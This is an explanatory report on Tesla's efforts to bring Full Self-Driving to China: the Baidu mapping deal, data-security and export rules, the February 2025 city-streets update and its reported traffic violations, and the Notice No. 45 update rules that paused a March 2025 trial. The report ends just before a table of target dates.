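# Tesla's Full Self-Driving in China: mapping and data approvals, the 2025 city-streets rollout, and the rules that followed

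## The 2024 mapping deal with Baidu and the data-security clearance

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package. It steers, brakes and follows a route on most roads, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla has sought to offer the same software in China, its second-largest market, since at least 2024. By December 2026 it had obtained only a "partial approval" there, according to *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 智通财经. Two events in late April 2024 had seemed to bring the launch close: a mapping agreement with the Chinese search company Baidu, and the inclusion of two Tesla models on an industry list of cars that meet data-security requirements.

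Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, not autonomous driving. China grades driving automation under a national standard, GB/T 40429-2021. Tesla's update notice to Chinese owners in December 2026 put FSD at Level 2, or "combined driver assistance", according to *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026). At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver stays responsible and must watch the road. A car can turn left at a busy junction by itself and still be Level 2, because the level depends on who has to be watching.

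In the spring of 2024, FSD cost 64,000 yuan (about $8,840) in China and was not available by subscription, the electric-car news site CnEVPost reported. Enhanced Autopilot, a lesser package, cost half as much, and from 27 April 2024 owners could also subscribe to it for 699 yuan a month. FSD buyers got little for the extra money. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Finally Pushes Its FSD-Based Assisted Driving to Owners in China*, describes the Chinese version before the later upgrades as supervised navigation on highways, and Lim (2024), in *Why Tesla's Elon Musk is lobbying Beijing*, wrote that FSD was not available in China. Tesla did not add city-street driving until February 2025. Hotham and Lin (2024), in *Tesla wins key China security clearance during Musk visit*, reported that Zhong Shi, an analyst with the China Automobile Dealers Association, saw little willingness among Chinese Tesla owners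 to pay for FSD because many domestic makers offered similar features free or at a discount.

### Why a car with cameras counts as a surveyor

China restricts precise geographic data for national security reasons, so anyone who surveys needs a state licence, called the mapping qualification. After the Ministry of State Security warned about covert mapping in October 2024, Liu, Zhao and colleagues explained that raw survey data can include exact measurements of military bases, which foreign parties could use to mark critical sites.

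The Surveying and Mapping Law defines surveying broadly, as measuring, collecting and representing the shape, size, position and attributes of natural features or man-made structures on the ground, as well as processing the results or supplying them to others. Read literally, this covers much of what a modern car does, and for years companies in the industry disagreed about how literally to read it. The Ministry of Natural Resources settled the main point in an August 2022 notice, which *简评《自然资源部关于促进智能网联汽车发展维护测绘地理信息安全的通知》*, by the Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2022), analyses article by article. Under the notice, a connected car's sensors are surveying when they collect, store, transmit or process coordinates, images or point clouds (sets of points measured in three dimensions) of the car and the road facilities around it, including during road tests.

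This definition does not require a finished map, so it could cover Tesla's cars, which are meant to recognise lanes and junctions from live camera images without a stored high-definition map. Bloomberg's *Tesla Seals Deal for China Maps, Whether Musk Wants Them or Not* (2024) said only that systems that in effect build a map as they drive "may" fall under the licensing rule. A second ministry notice, No. 139 of 26 July 2024, was more explicit. According to Duan, Wang and Zuo, also of Han Kun, it classed video, still images and other "environment perception data" as geographic information, and listed maps for driver assistance among the navigation maps that only licensed firms may produce.

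Under the 2022 notice, someone who only uses driver assistance is not surveying. The duty falls on the carmaker, service provider or software supplier that handles the data, which can obtain a surveying licence itself or hire a firm that has one. A foreign carmaker can only hire a licensed firm, because China bars foreign investment in navigation-map production and mobile ground surveying, though some related categories, such as internet map services, remain open.

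Bloomberg reported that around 20 organisations held the top licence, all of them Chinese companies or geographic information departments, while Reuters' *Baidu, Tesla agree on mapping deal for FSD in China, say sources* (2024) put the number at a dozen. An applicant needs its own mapping and navigation system, high-end equipment and a set number of qualified examiners. Baidu met these requirements and had supplied the ordinary navigation map in Chinese Teslas since 2020.

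Tesla could therefore need a mapping partner even if it didn't use the partner's maps. In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called high-definition maps one of the "two main crutches" of self-driving, along with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Andrew Grant, an analyst at BloombergNEF, doubted that Tesla would suddenly start relying on such maps in China. He thought it more likely that Baidu would store and process the data Tesla's cars collected, which would assure the government that sensitive data was not ending up in a Tesla supercomputer abroad.

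### Musk's two days in Beijing

CnEVPost (2024) reported that Musk landed in Beijing on 28 April 2024 as a guest of the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade and met Premier Li Qiang that day. Eight days earlier, asked on X when FSD would reach China, Musk had replied that it "may be possible very soon". State media reported that Li praised Tesla as a success of economic cooperation between China and the United States, but did not mention whether the two had discussed FSD. An anonymous source told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessLIVE, that the agenda included the FSD rollout and permission to transfer driving data overseas. China Daily's *Sources* (2024), also citing anonymous sources, added a third item, the removal of restrictions on where Teslas may drive and park.

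The list of compliant cars came out that evening. News of the Baidu agreement followed on Monday, and Musk flew home the same day. Tesla's shares closed more than 15 percent higher in New York.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Baidu would let Tesla use its mapping licence to collect data on public roads. Baidu would also provide lane-level navigation, which is more precise than the road-level map Tesla already had. Reuters explained that the licence would let Tesla's fleet legally record road layouts, traffic signs and nearby buildings. Bloomberg also reported the deal, citing unnamed people. Reuters did not know whether Tesla or Baidu would own the collected data, and Bloomberg did not know how the lane-level maps would fit into Tesla's system or whether Tesla would have to alter FSD to use them. At a news conference on 20 April, Baidu had named Tesla as one of several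 partners but had not specifically mentioned FSD.

Baidu confirmed part of this over the weekend of 8 and 9 June, when it announced that it would provide lane-level navigation to Tesla vehicles, according to The Washington Times (2024). The loan of the licence, the part that mattered legally, still rested on the anonymous accounts from April.

Notice No. 139, issued seven weeks after Baidu's announcement, was relevant to the question Reuters had left open. Under the notice, data that cars collect for navigation, map production or map updating must go directly to a firm licensed to make navigation maps, and no other company or person may access it. Duan and colleagues read this as a response to partnerships that had existed in name only, where a carmaker signed with a licence holder but kept handling the raw data itself. In their view, the notice clarified existing duties and added no new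 ones.

The clearest example of how a carmaker can still learn from its own cars under such a rule is a trial guideline that Shanghai's planning authority issued in August 2025, 上海市规划和自然资源局's *上海市智能网联汽车测绘地理信息安全管理导则（试行）* (2025). It governs the city's pilot projects and serves as a reference for other connected-car work there. Cars upload data only after certain events, such as a safety incident, a driver taking over from the system or a change in the road. The data goes first to a cloud that only the map company controls, where its staff check, clean and filter it. It then moves one way into a second cloud, where the carmaker may label it and train driving software on it under the map company's supervision. Nobody may access the second cloud from abroad.

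### The list of compliant cars

The data-security clearance, which was unrelated to maps, followed tests run by the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM), an industry body, and the national computer emergency response centre, according to Xinhua's *China publishes list of intelligent cars compliant with data security requirements* (2024). Carmakers voluntarily submitted cars launched in 2022 and 2023. Testing began in November 2023, five months before Musk's visit, so the visit may have affected when the list was published but cannot explain why the tests took place.

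Seventy-six models from six companies passed. Tesla's were the 2022 and 2023 versions of the Model 3 and Model Y built in Shanghai. The other companies were BYD, Li Auto, NIO, Hozon and Lotus. Yicai called Tesla the first foreign carmaker to meet the requirements. A later round of testing cleared 49 models from 13 makers, including FAW Toyota and Volkswagen, according to MLex's *FAW Toyota, Volkswagen among automakers meeting China's criteria for data security* (2025).

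The newsletter Geopolitechs translated CAAM's notice in full, with its annex on standards and methods. The four requirements were these:

| Requirement | What the car or its maker had to do | How the testers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymise faces outside the car | Release no exterior data before anonymising it; detect at least 90% of faces and number plates in video and images | Sampled data from the car and measured the result |
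| Collect no cabin data by default | Begin only after the driver opts in by button or touchscreen; offer an easy way to stop; seek separate consent for each item of sensitive personal information, and never permanent consent | Tried the functions inside the car |
| Process cabin data in the car | Send none out, except for voice recognition, remote viewing of the cabin, cloud storage or legally required transfers to authorities | Captured and analysed the car's outside communications |
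| Give conspicuous notice | Tell people what data the maker processes, when and why, where it keeps the data and for how long, how to copy or delete it, and whom to contact | Read the privacy agreement online, in the car or in the phone app |

These are privacy tests, and they are fairly undemanding in places. A 90 percent floor allows one face or number plate in ten to be missed, and the exception for cloud storage considerably weakens the third requirement. More importantly, a car could pass all four tests while recording the shape of every road it drove along. The tests also did not cover how the cars drove.

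CAAM is also not a regulator, so its list could not license anything. The South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk in China* quotes Chen Jinzhu, who runs a car-service consultancy in Shanghai, as expecting the list to carry weight with policymakers anyway because the government backs the association. That is a plausible guess.

### Data in Shanghai, and permission to send it abroad

CAAM's tests drew on trial provisions on automotive data security that five Chinese agencies issued on 16 August 2021 and brought into force that October. Geopolitechs argues that connected-car data had long been on the regulators' agenda, but that they moved much faster once worries about Tesla surfaced. The timing is consistent with this, since the military barred Teslas from its compounds in March 2021 and a draft of the provisions appeared on 12 May. But the provisions apply to every carmaker, and the timing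 alone is weak evidence that worries about Tesla prompted the regulators to move faster.

Tesla responded quickly, announcing on 25 May 2021 that it had set up a data centre in China and would store there all data from cars sold on the mainland. Geopolitechs dates the Shanghai centre's completion to May 2021, while 林 and 智通财经 date it to October. Tesla presented local storage as its own commitment, but the Reuters report on BusinessLIVE said regulators had required it since 2021, leaving Tesla unable to send any of its Chinese fleet's data to the United States.

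Musk hoped to change that on the April trip, so that Tesla could train its driving software on Chinese data abroad. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush thought such permission would be a "game changer". Neither of the weekend's two successes gave Tesla that permission. The CAAM tests covered the data that leaves the car, not its export from China. Baidu's licence, if anything, tied the data more closely to China. Under the 2022 notice, a company must obtain approval for external release or pass an official map review before it sends mapping data overseas, and must halt any transfer until it has done so. Under Notice No. 139, the rules on security assessments for data exports also apply.

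The rules also made it difficult to export car data when Musk asked. *行稳致远*, by the Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), explains that until early 2026 the rules classed some car data as protected "important data" by its type alone, without thresholds or reference to its use. Companies with sound business reasons struggled to export even data with little bearing on national security. Eight government bodies, including the industry ministry (MIIT) and the internet regulator, published more detailed guidance on 3 February 2026, which DLA Piper (2026) summarised in English. Storing data in Shanghai and reading it from California would not have avoided the export rules. The consultation draft of that guidance, 交通运输部's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), counted it as an export when a foreign organisation or person queries or downloads data held in China.

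### Were the bans on Teslas lifted?

The site bans came from the same worry about cameras. After the military's March 2021 order, ministries and local governments began turning Teslas away, and later press reports added hospitals and research institutes to the list. Fortune (2022) reported that police in Chengdu directed Teslas away from parts of the city during a 2022 visit by President Xi Jinping, and that Beidaihe, the resort where the party leadership holds its summer retreat, barred them soon after. Chengdu restricted them again for Xi's visit in July 2023, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a news agency story that Fortune (2023) ran. Some airports also banned them.

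On the day CAAM released its list, Chinese media reported that Tesla had announced that localities were gradually lifting these restrictions. Geopolitechs noted that neither CAAM nor the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, mentioned this. China Daily's sources said Tesla was still negotiating over the restrictions on 29 April, which suggests they were still in place.

Restrictions on Teslas eased somewhat, though not all of the easing can be credited to the data-security clearance. An airport in central China had already dropped its ban after Tesla explained that neither it nor the owners could view footage from the cameras of cars parked there, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Airport Lifts Tesla Ban After Sentry Mode Clarification*. Then in June 2024 the eastern province of Jiangsu put the Model Y on a list of cars that its government and party offices could buy. Reuters' *Tesla cars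 for first time on Chinese government purchase list* (2024) reported that this was the first time Teslas had been eligible for official purchase in China. A provincial official explained that there were "no relevant documents prohibiting its inclusion", according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese government approves official purchases of Tesla's Model Y*.

Tesla's place on one province's procurement list does not give its cars access to military sites in another. The only evidence for 2026 is a joking social-media post, 安静文艺范儿 (2026), *中科院研究所外停放多辆特斯拉,疑因禁止入内*, about Teslas lined up outside an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, supposedly because the institute would not let them in. The post is hearsay and supports very little. The safest reading is that some places relaxed their rules and that no national order ended the bans.

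### The "final regulatory hurdle"

Reuters' two sources said that the Baidu deal cleared a final regulatory hurdle for FSD in China. Around the same time, Lim cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of "tentative approval" by Chinese officials, and Bloomberg reported approval in principle. Tesla, however, told *The Beijing News* that it had no timetable for bringing FSD to China.

The claim was wrong, and Reuters soon stopped relying on it. In its fuller report on the trip, Reuters called the deal a "key step" and said it was unclear which other approvals, if any, Tesla still needed. The main one it lacked was permission for the driving functions themselves. A mapping licence determines who may collect data about roads, while vehicle regulators decide whether a carmaker may add city driving to cars it has already sold. The law firm CMS notes that makers must file such over-the-air updates with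 both MIIT and the market regulator (SAMR). In June, The Washington Times still described Tesla as lacking government approval. Tesla also lacked permission to export data. It could in principle launch without that permission, but it would have less Chinese driving data for training its software.

The sources may have meant the last hurdle on the mapping side, and they may have been right about that, because Tesla could not lawfully have collected road data without a licensed partner. But investors and owners understood the claim more broadly. When Tesla began releasing the fuller package 31 months later, on 4 December 2026, AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) still described the effort as "long-delayed".

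## The February 2025 city-streets update and the reported traffic violations

On 25 February 2025, ten months after Musk's trip to Beijing, Tesla began sending Chinese owners update 2024.45.32.12, which extended its driver assistance from highways to city streets. The new features were part of Navigate on Autopilot, Tesla's version of navigation-assisted driving. Gabriella summarised the release notes in *Tesla China rolls out OTA update with urban Autopilot enhancement*, for the car-industry news service Gasgoo. On a planned route, the car takes exits, recognises traffic lights, and goes straight, turns or makes a U-turn at junctions. It changes lanes to suit its speed and route. If the driver sets no destination, the car chooses a path based on road conditions.

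The update also switched on the camera above the rear-view mirror to check whether the driver is watching the road. If the driver seems distracted while using driver assistance, the car warns them. Tesla told owners that the car processes this video on board and that nobody, including Tesla, can view it.

Few owners could use the update at first. Tesla released it in batches, only to people who had bought the FSD package and whose cars had the newer HW4 computer, according to CarNewsChina's *No, Tesla didn’t start FSD rollout in China* (2025). The eligible cars were Model 3s and Model Ys built from February 2024 and the latest Model S and Model X. This requirement excluded some of the earliest buyers. Geopolitechs' *Think Tank Affiliated with Xinhua News Agency* mentions an owner who paid 56,000 yuan for FSD with a Model 3 in 2019, about five years before the cutoff. Tesla does not disclose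 how many customers have paid for the package, but Fan (2025), in *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China*, described take-up in China as limited.

### Why Tesla did not call it FSD

Tesla's WeChat statement described the new function as "automatic Autopilot-assisted driving on city streets", according to Teng's (2025) AFP report, *Tesla rolls out advanced self-driving functions in China*. Tesla kept the letters FSD in the name of the paid package but lengthened the Chinese name to one meaning "FSD intelligent assisted driving". CarNewsChina guessed that Tesla wanted to play down the words "full self-driving" for the regulator. A source inside Tesla China told the site that Tesla presented the function itself as a navigation update because limited Chinese training data made the system less capable than the American one. CarNewsChina expected Tesla to relaunch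 it as FSD if it became good enough.

On paper, the Chinese release differed little from the US version. Teng called its functions similar to those of FSD in the United States, and Reuters and the bloggers who tested it identified the software as Version 13, the generation Tesla was then developing in the United States. Dou, in *Tesla Upgrades Autopilot in China on Road to Full Self-Driving*, distinguished FSD, meant for complex traffic, from Autopilot, meant for routine driving. That distinction fits poorly with an update that handled traffic lights and U-turns in Chinese cities. The more important difference from the US version was how well the car performed these functions on Chinese roads. CarNewsChina's source said it could not cope with some local situations, such as bus lanes.

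Owners had expected more from the update. In September 2024 Tesla had said it would launch FSD in China in the first quarter of 2025 if regulators agreed. When the update arrived, BYD had just begun offering driver assistance at no extra charge on most of its models. One owner, Lu Panpan, complained to Reuters of "a knowingly restricted system", according to Automotive World.

### Chen Zhen's drive in Beijing

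Owners and car reviewers began filming the new features at once. The most widely reported video came from Chen Zhen, a car blogger who posted a drive through Beijing on the social network Weibo. Carscoops counted at least seven traffic violations in it. The car repeatedly entered lanes reserved for bicycles, motorbikes and scooters. At one junction, where a police car was waiting, it mistook a bicycle lane for a right-turn lane. It also crossed solid white lines to change lanes on several stretches of road. Automotive World also reported that it drove straight ahead from turning lanes.

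Reports differ on whether Chen was fined. Automotive World reported "seven fines" and Electrek's *Tesla drivers are racking up fines using FSD in China* reported seven tickets, while Carscoops mentioned only violations. None of the three cites a penalty notice. Electrek also quotes CarNewsChina as saying that many livestreamers were counting the violations they saw and the licence points that "would have been" lost, so the seven is probably a count of errors visible in the video. Electrek notes that cameras monitor many Chinese roads and that fines follow automatically, so some of these errors may have led to fines later, but there is no evidence that Chen received seven.

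The licence points can be worked out from the Ministry of Public Security's points rules, in force since April 2022. Points add up over a 12-month period, and at 12 the police keep the licence until the driver has completed seven days of study and passed an exam. These are the entries closest to the errors that Tesla drivers reported:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Crossing a solid line, or otherwise ignoring a prohibitory sign or marking | 1 |
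| Driving in a bicycle lane on an ordinary street | Not listed; 1 if police treat it as ignoring a prohibitory sign or marking |
| Going straight from a turn lane on an ordinary street | Not listed; 1 if police treat it as ignoring a prohibitory sign or marking |
| Using the wrong lane on a motorway or urban expressway | 3 |
| Driving against the traffic on an ordinary street | 3 |
| Disobeying a traffic light | 6 |

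If all seven of Chen's violations took place on ordinary streets and each counted as ignoring a prohibitory marking, they would add up to seven points, five short of the 12-point limit. If only the solid-line crossings counted, the total would be lower, perhaps two or three, though no report gives the exact split. Chen would not have lost the licence over one such drive, but could have over two in a year. Red lights are a much greater risk, because running two is enough to reach the limit.

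All of this applies only if the driver is fined, because police record points only when they issue a penalty. A minor offence that ends in a warning carries no points.

### What the other tests found

Other drivers reported problems similar to Chen's. The state-owned news outlet Shine reported that a Chinese review team tested a Model Y against two domestic cars. The Tesla committed 34 violations, and its driver had to intervene 24 times. Viewers of other livestreams saw Teslas run red lights, fail to recognise green ones and, in one case, mistake red balloons for traffic lights.

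AutoLab, a Chinese channel on Weibo, livestreamed several side-by-side drives. Bobylev (2025) reviewed them for CarNewsChina in *Comparison of Tesla “FSD” in China with ADAS systems of Xpeng, Xiaomi*. The table combines the counts from those drives with Shine's.

| Test | Tesla takeovers | Rival's takeovers | Violations, where counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shine, against the Li Auto L7 | 24 | 9 | Tesla 34, L7 14 |
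| Shine, against the Aito M9 | 24 | 12 | Tesla 34, M9 14 |
| AutoLab, against the Xiaomi SU7 (81 minutes) | 6 | 0 | Not given |
| AutoLab, against the Li Auto L9 (over 3 hours) | 16 | 10 | Not given |
| AutoLab, against the Smart #5 (about 90 minutes) | 9 | 5 | Not given |

The Tesla did worse in every row. In another AutoLab test, on roundabouts, it failed one of four manoeuvres, while the Xpeng P7+ failed none. When another car was in the lane to its left, the Tesla often could not move over in time for its turn, so the driver had to take control.

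Reviewers also praised parts of the system. CarNewsChina summed up the early livestreams and owner comments as "pretty good, but with lots of bugs", and drivers were impressed by how natural the driving felt. Bobylev considered the system competitive despite its takeover counts. The Driven described a livestream with more than 6,000 viewers in which a Tesla handled city junctions and merges. In another video, a Tesla waited for the barrier of an underground car park to rise, then drove down several dimly lit levels, avoiding pedestrians.

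The most favourable result came five months later, from a hazard test by the state broadcaster CCTV and Dongchedi, a car-information platform backed by ByteDance. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five of six highway scenarios, the best result among 36 models, according to Pakistan Today (2025). The Aito M9, which had done better than the Tesla in Shine's test, failed three, and Xiaomi's SU7 passed only one. TechNode (2025) reported that the Model 3 was much better than the other cars at detecting a construction barrier and steering around broken-down vehicles. These results are compatible with the livestreams, because a car can be very good at avoiding a stopped lorry on a highway and still fail to recognise a bicycle lane.

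### Why the videos cannot give an error rate

The reports on Chen's drive and the Shine test don't give enough information to calculate an error rate, because they include neither the distance driven nor the number of junctions crossed. The videos that spread are also not a random sample. A drive with seven violations is more likely to make news than an uneventful commute, and a reviewer testing the system may deliberately choose difficult streets. Enthusiasts and Tesla, which shared flattering owner comments on X, have the opposite bias.

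Even within one drive, the counts depend on how soon the driver takes over, because an early takeover prevents a violation that would otherwise be recorded. Some takeovers also have nothing to do with errors. In the Xiaomi comparison, the Tesla driver took control once to change the route, and the two cars did not follow exactly the same roads. The side-by-side drives are still the best of this evidence because the cars faced similar traffic. Their results agree, which suggests that Tesla was behind several rivals at city driving in early 2025, but they don't establish how far behind it was or how the cars compare with an unassisted human driver.

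Police records of fines would be better evidence, but there appears to be no public official count of violations committed with Tesla's system engaged. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in February 2026 that many owners had shared tickets for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes. Some joked that they did not have enough licence points for all their tickets, while others praised the system for "driving like a human". The report shows that the problems persisted for a year, but it gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether they became rarer.

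Chen's opinion later changed. Basenor's blog post *Influential Chinese Auto Creator Revises Tesla FSD Opinion* reported in July 2026 that Chen considered Version 14 the only system that truly drives like a human. Version 14 is later software than the February 2025 update, and Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so it has an interest in publicising praise of Tesla's software.

### Too little Chinese training

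On Tesla's earnings call in late January 2025, four weeks before the release, Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges in making FSD work in China (transcript in Fortune, 2025). Many bus lanes are closed to cars only at certain hours, so the car has to read the sign and know the time. A driver who enters at the wrong hour gets an automatic ticket.

Tesla's larger difficulty was teaching the system any local rules at all. According to the Xinhua-affiliated think-tank commentary that Geopolitechs translated, Tesla's driving network learns mainly by imitating recorded human driving and needs at least a million video clips to perform acceptably. Tesla had plenty of cars in China to record them, but Musk said that China would not let it send training video abroad and that the US government "won't let us do training in China" (quoted in Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis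 has been stymied in China*). Musk did not say which American rule he meant, but the commentary points to export controls on the advanced Nvidia chips that Tesla uses for training.

Tesla worked around this by training on publicly available online videos of Chinese streets, which Musk said could teach the system street signs and traffic rules. Engineers also added bus lanes to a simulator. Musk predicted on the same call that FSD would run without supervision in almost every market by the end of 2025, with regulation the only obstacle. The version that reached Chinese owners in February needed supervision and still could not handle bus lanes.

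Livestreamers also noticed that the navigation sometimes showed the car in the wrong lane. Reuters reported on 13 March 2025 that Baidu had sent a group of mapping engineers to Tesla's Beijing office in the preceding weeks to better integrate Baidu's lane markings and traffic-light data with Version 13. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources blamed the frequent violations on insufficient training for Chinese roads. According to Reuters, FSD does not need accurate or current navigation maps in the United States because local training makes up for their errors. Better maps could therefore partly replace the driving data that Tesla could not use.

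Tesla denied the report the next day. Liao (2025), in *Tesla Reportedly Says Baidu Tie-Up Is on China Map Navigation, Not FSD*, cites Tesla's statement to *Shanghai Securities News* that it was working with Baidu only on map navigation. CarNewsChina's *Tesla denies FSD collaboration rumors with Baidu* (2025) also reported Tesla as saying that the partnership did not extend to improving driver assistance. The initial report and Tesla's denial may conflict less than they appear to, because Baidu had already agreed to supply lane-level navigation, and better lane data would probably improve the driving of a car that follows a navigation route. But the claim that engineers worked on FSD itself comes from two unnamed people.

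### The same mistakes in the United States

FSD also breaks traffic laws in the United States, where Tesla can train on its own fleet's video, so a shortage of Chinese data probably doesn't explain all the violations reported in China. On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries.

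NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars with FSD engaged running red lights or failing in related ways at traffic signals, along with reports of six crashes. Several of these incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Eighteen complaints, two crash reports and two media reports described cars moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. A smaller group of reports described cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from through lanes, much as Chen's car had done in Beijing.

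EVMagz reported that NHTSA later raised its total to 80 violations and gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer further questions. In about March 2026, CBT News still described the red-light inquiry as active. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed or upgraded it. NHTSA has upgraded a separate FSD inquiry, into how the system handles poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, which is the more advanced stage.

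The American cases weaken the training-data explanation without refuting it. Red-light and turn-lane errors occur even where Tesla has ample local video, so some would probably have occurred in China whatever the data rules. Bicycle-lane and bus-lane errors fit the explanation better, since they depend on local rules and are not among the main patterns in NHTSA's file. The Chinese rivals in Shine's test also weaken the explanation, because each committed 14 violations even though their makers did not have Tesla's data-export problem. Local data may account for part of the difference between 14 and 34, but NHTSA's figures do not show how much, because they too come mostly from complaints and give no distance driven.

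### Who pays when the system errs

In China, traffic violation points go to the person driving, with no exception for driver assistance, which is consistent with the system's Level 2 status. A driver cannot lawfully pay someone else to take the points. The police can impose a fine of up to three times the sum paid, capped at 50,000 yuan, on anyone who tries. NHTSA describes the same division of responsibility in the United States, where the driver must obey traffic laws even while FSD is steering.

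Later in 2025, a Model 3 driver was livestreaming on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, when the car moved into the oncoming lane and hit another vehicle head-on. Nobody was critically hurt. The driver at first withheld the footage while seeking compensation from Tesla, then released it. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver crashes during livestream desmonstrating ‘Full Self-Driving’ features*, the footage clearly shows that FSD was active and began the lane change. Electrek thought Tesla was unlikely to pay, because the company always maintains that it is not responsible for what happens while its driver assistance is in use.

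## The paused trial of March 2025 and the route to the December 2026 release

Few owners had received the city-streets update when China changed its rules for sending new software to cars. In late February 2025, MIIT and SAMR issued Notice No. 45, which covers cars with combined driver assistance (Level 2) that can receive over-the-air updates. In March, Tesla announced a free trial of FSD and paused it within a week. The fuller package did not reach owners until 4 December 2026.

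### What Notice No. 45 requires

Before the notice, MIIT checked new models and SAMR watched over the cars already on the road. The two agencies' official explanation, published on 4 March 2025, presents the notice as a way to join up the two systems. The ministry's record of each approved model now has to include details of its driver assistance, and a carmaker needs permission for an update that alters those details. The notice divides updates into four classes:

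| What the update does | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with both agencies, then release it |
| Changes the main technical parameters | Obtain a product change permit and file the update, then release it |
| Affects autonomous driving, meaning Level 3 and above | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting new vehicles |
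| Fixes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once; if the fix changes the main parameters, obtain a change permit before resuming production |

The official explanation does not assign city driving to any of these classes, so the class of Tesla's update has to be inferred. The class for autonomous driving does not apply, because the system is Level 2 regardless of its name. The update most likely counts as a change to the main technical parameters, which would require a change permit as well as a filing. The notice's second annex lists the new parameters, which include the types of road and the speeds at which lane keeping and lane changing work. Extending these functions from highways to city streets changes the supported road types. The list also includes the main version number of the driving software, which marks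 changes to its architecture, so a new generation of FSD might need a permit even if it worked on the same roads as the old one.

This reasoning does not fully cover the first months, because the parameters were new and the ministry had no earlier entries to compare changes against. Makers of models already on sale had until 1 June 2025 to send both agencies the missing parameters, with test reports or other evidence. Where no national standard covered a test, they could submit their own results. It is unclear how the agencies treated updates released before that date.

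The notice also introduced accident reporting. Carmakers have 48 hours to report a crash that happens while driver assistance is in use, or 24 hours if someone is hurt or killed or the crash has a major social impact. An airbag deployment is enough to require a report. Carmakers also send the agencies quarterly and annual reports on safety-related events. According to CMS, these reports give the number of cars with driver assistance and the total time and distance driven with it on. The livestreams of Tesla's violations don't include distance, although traffic violations are not among the events CMS lists.

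The first annex also requires a carmaker to explain an update's purpose and effects and get the owner's confirmation before installing it. The notice itself sets no penalties, but CMS points to existing law, under which fines range from 10,000 yuan for some filing failures to 1 million yuan for a carmaker that keeps refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation.

### Was the notice a response to Tesla?

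CMS dates the notice to 25 February 2025, the day Tesla began its city-streets rollout. TÜV Rheinland's *China* gives 28 February as the day it was published and took effect, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's notice on approval, recall* gives the same effective date. The agencies probably signed the notice on the 25th and published it on the 28th, which would mean Tesla started its rollout before the final text was public.

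Work on the text began too early for it to be a reaction to that rollout. The agencies started their research in 2023 and, after hearing from Chinese and foreign carmakers, opened a draft to public comment in August 2024. That draft already contained the 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines. It also required makers to file every update before releasing it, and to declare any change in technical parameters to MIIT before filing. Tesla would have had to go to the ministry under the draft as well.

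42HOW's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's major opinion* (2021) reported that the ministry had already banned unauthorised updates to autonomous driving functions and vehicle parameters in August 2021. Regulators also had ample reason to tighten the rules regardless of Tesla. By the end of 2024, carmakers had reported 4,047 update campaigns to SAMR, covering 486 million updates to individual cars, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. In 2024 alone they used over-the-air updates to recall about 4.07 million cars, more than three times as many as the year before.

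The final notice added the four classes to the draft and replaced its deadline of 30 working days for existing models with the fixed date of 1 June. It also seems to have dropped the draft's requirement that carmakers report cases where the driver chose to take over, which CMS does not list among the final requirements. There is no evidence that Tesla's plans, public since September 2024, influenced these revisions or the date of publication, though they could have.

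### The trial that stopped within a week

On 17 March 2025, Tesla announced that it would offer FSD free from that day until 16 April. The offer was open to cars with HW4, according to KrASIA's *Tesla forced to suspend China FSD trial under stricter update rules*. Some owners soon complained that the software had not arrived.

Tesla's customer support answered on 24 March in a comment under a Weibo post by Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president. In the comment, quoted in The Edge Malaysia's *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025), a Reuters report, Tesla assured owners that "all parties are actively advancing the relevant process" and asked them to wait patiently, but gave no date.

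The quoted words do not mention Notice No. 45. Caixin's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Trial in China Delayed by Regulatory Checks* (2025) links the pause to the notice, reporting that Tesla was seeking approval for both software and hardware under the new rules. KrASIA also attributes this reason to Tesla. Reuters imprecisely described the rules as requiring approval for updates related to autonomous driving, which fall under a separate class. But Tesla would still have needed approval if the update changed the main technical parameters.

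It is less clear how far the trial got. KrASIA wrote that Tesla halted it days after launch, while Caixin reported that some users never received the trial. Both reports can be true, because Tesla usually releases software in batches.

### What paying owners could still use

Accounts conflict over what happened to the city-streets features Tesla sent to paying owners in February. Reuters wrote in a December 2026 report on AsiaOne that Tesla had quickly suspended the rollout and that owners had since had only limited highway navigation. By this account, owners who bought FSD lost the city-streets features for more than a year and a half.

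Other evidence suggests that owners kept the city-driving features released in February 2025. 林 describes that release and the March trial separately, and mentions a pause only for the trial. According to Internet Info Agency, the traffic tickets that owners were still sharing in February 2026 included some for city-driving errors.

Reuters' description fits most Tesla owners in China, who had either an older computer or a cheaper package. Tesla most likely stopped extending city driving to more cars in March 2025 and left it working for the FSD buyers who already had it. The reason may have been legal, since the February release began before the agencies published the notice and the trial came after it, but Tesla has not explained why it treated the two differently.

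### Seven target dates

When the trial paused, Tesla had already missed one target for China and was about to miss another. The table compares its target dates with the results. Most of the dates come from 智通财经; Reuters reported the targets for 2025 and December 2026.

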